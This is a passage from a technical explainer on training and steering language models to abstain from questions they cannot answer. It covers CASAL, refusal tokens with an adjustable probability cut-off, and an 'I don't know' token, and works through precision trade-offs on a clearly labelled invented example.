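Both methods depend on the signal that decides when to steer. If the aim is just to abstain, a program could replace the answer with "I don't know" whenever that signal crosses a cut-off, without any steering. Steering has a clearer advantage when the model needs to write something more useful, such as a question about which object in the picture the user means.

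Training can build the choice between answering and abstaining into the model. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) first tests which questions a model can answer. It then makes one direction that encourages abstention on unknown questions and another that encourages correct answers on known ones. Adding these directions to the model's activations gives training targets, and the model learns to make the adjustment itself. As with R-Tuning, the trained model still has to tell known from unknown when given new questions.

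### Special tokens for declining

A developer can also give the model a token for declining and control how readily the model uses it. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), every reply in the fine-tuning data starts with either a refusal token or a token for ordinary responses. The model learns to write one of these tokens and then a matching reply. The reply may not match the token, so the researchers still used a language model to check whether each reply was a refusal. They also trained separate tokens for five categories of refusal, which could let a developer adjust how often the model declines for one reason without changing the others.

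Before writing a token, the model gives every candidate a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If only the two markers are in play, the model normally declines when the refusal marker has a probability above 50%. Adding a number b to that marker's score changes the cut-off:

- decline when the original probability of the refusal marker is above 1 / (1 + eᵇ)

The cut-off is 25% when b = 1.1 and 10% when b = 2.2. The next table uses an invented model that would get 55 of 100 questions right if it answered them all.

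| Probability of the refusal marker | Questions | Right if answered |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 | 27 |
| 10% to 25% | 30 | 18 |
| 25% to 50% | 20 | 7 |
| Above 50% | 20 | 3 |

Changing the cut-off gives these results:

| Decline when the probability is above | Attempt rate | Correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 100% | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| 50% | 80% | 52 | 28 | 65% |
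| 25% | 60% | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 10% | 30% | 27 | 3 | 90% |

A developer can move between these points on the trade-off curve without retraining the model, but can improve the curve itself only through the training that teaches the model when to use the marker.

*I Don't Know* (2024) adds a token that stands for missing knowledge. It then trains the model further on ordinary text, with a modified objective that moves probability to this token when the model is unsure what comes next. The method needs no set of questions labelled as known or unknown. Producing the token in place of a wrong answer would remove an error and raise precision.

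A refusal marker comes before the answer, so the model has to choose whether to respond based on the question. The "I don't know" token is an alternative to the words of the answer, at the point where the fact would appear. The model might have better information at that point, but the token also becomes more like an ordinary measure of confidence, since a model that is uncertain about a fact usually spreads its probability over several answers.

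Developers can use that probability as a cut-off without adding a refusal token. To see whether the token justifies the extra training, they should compare the two methods at the same attempt rate. If the invented model answered 60 questions chosen by the probability of its own answers and got 45 right, the refusal token would not have improved precision at that attempt rate.
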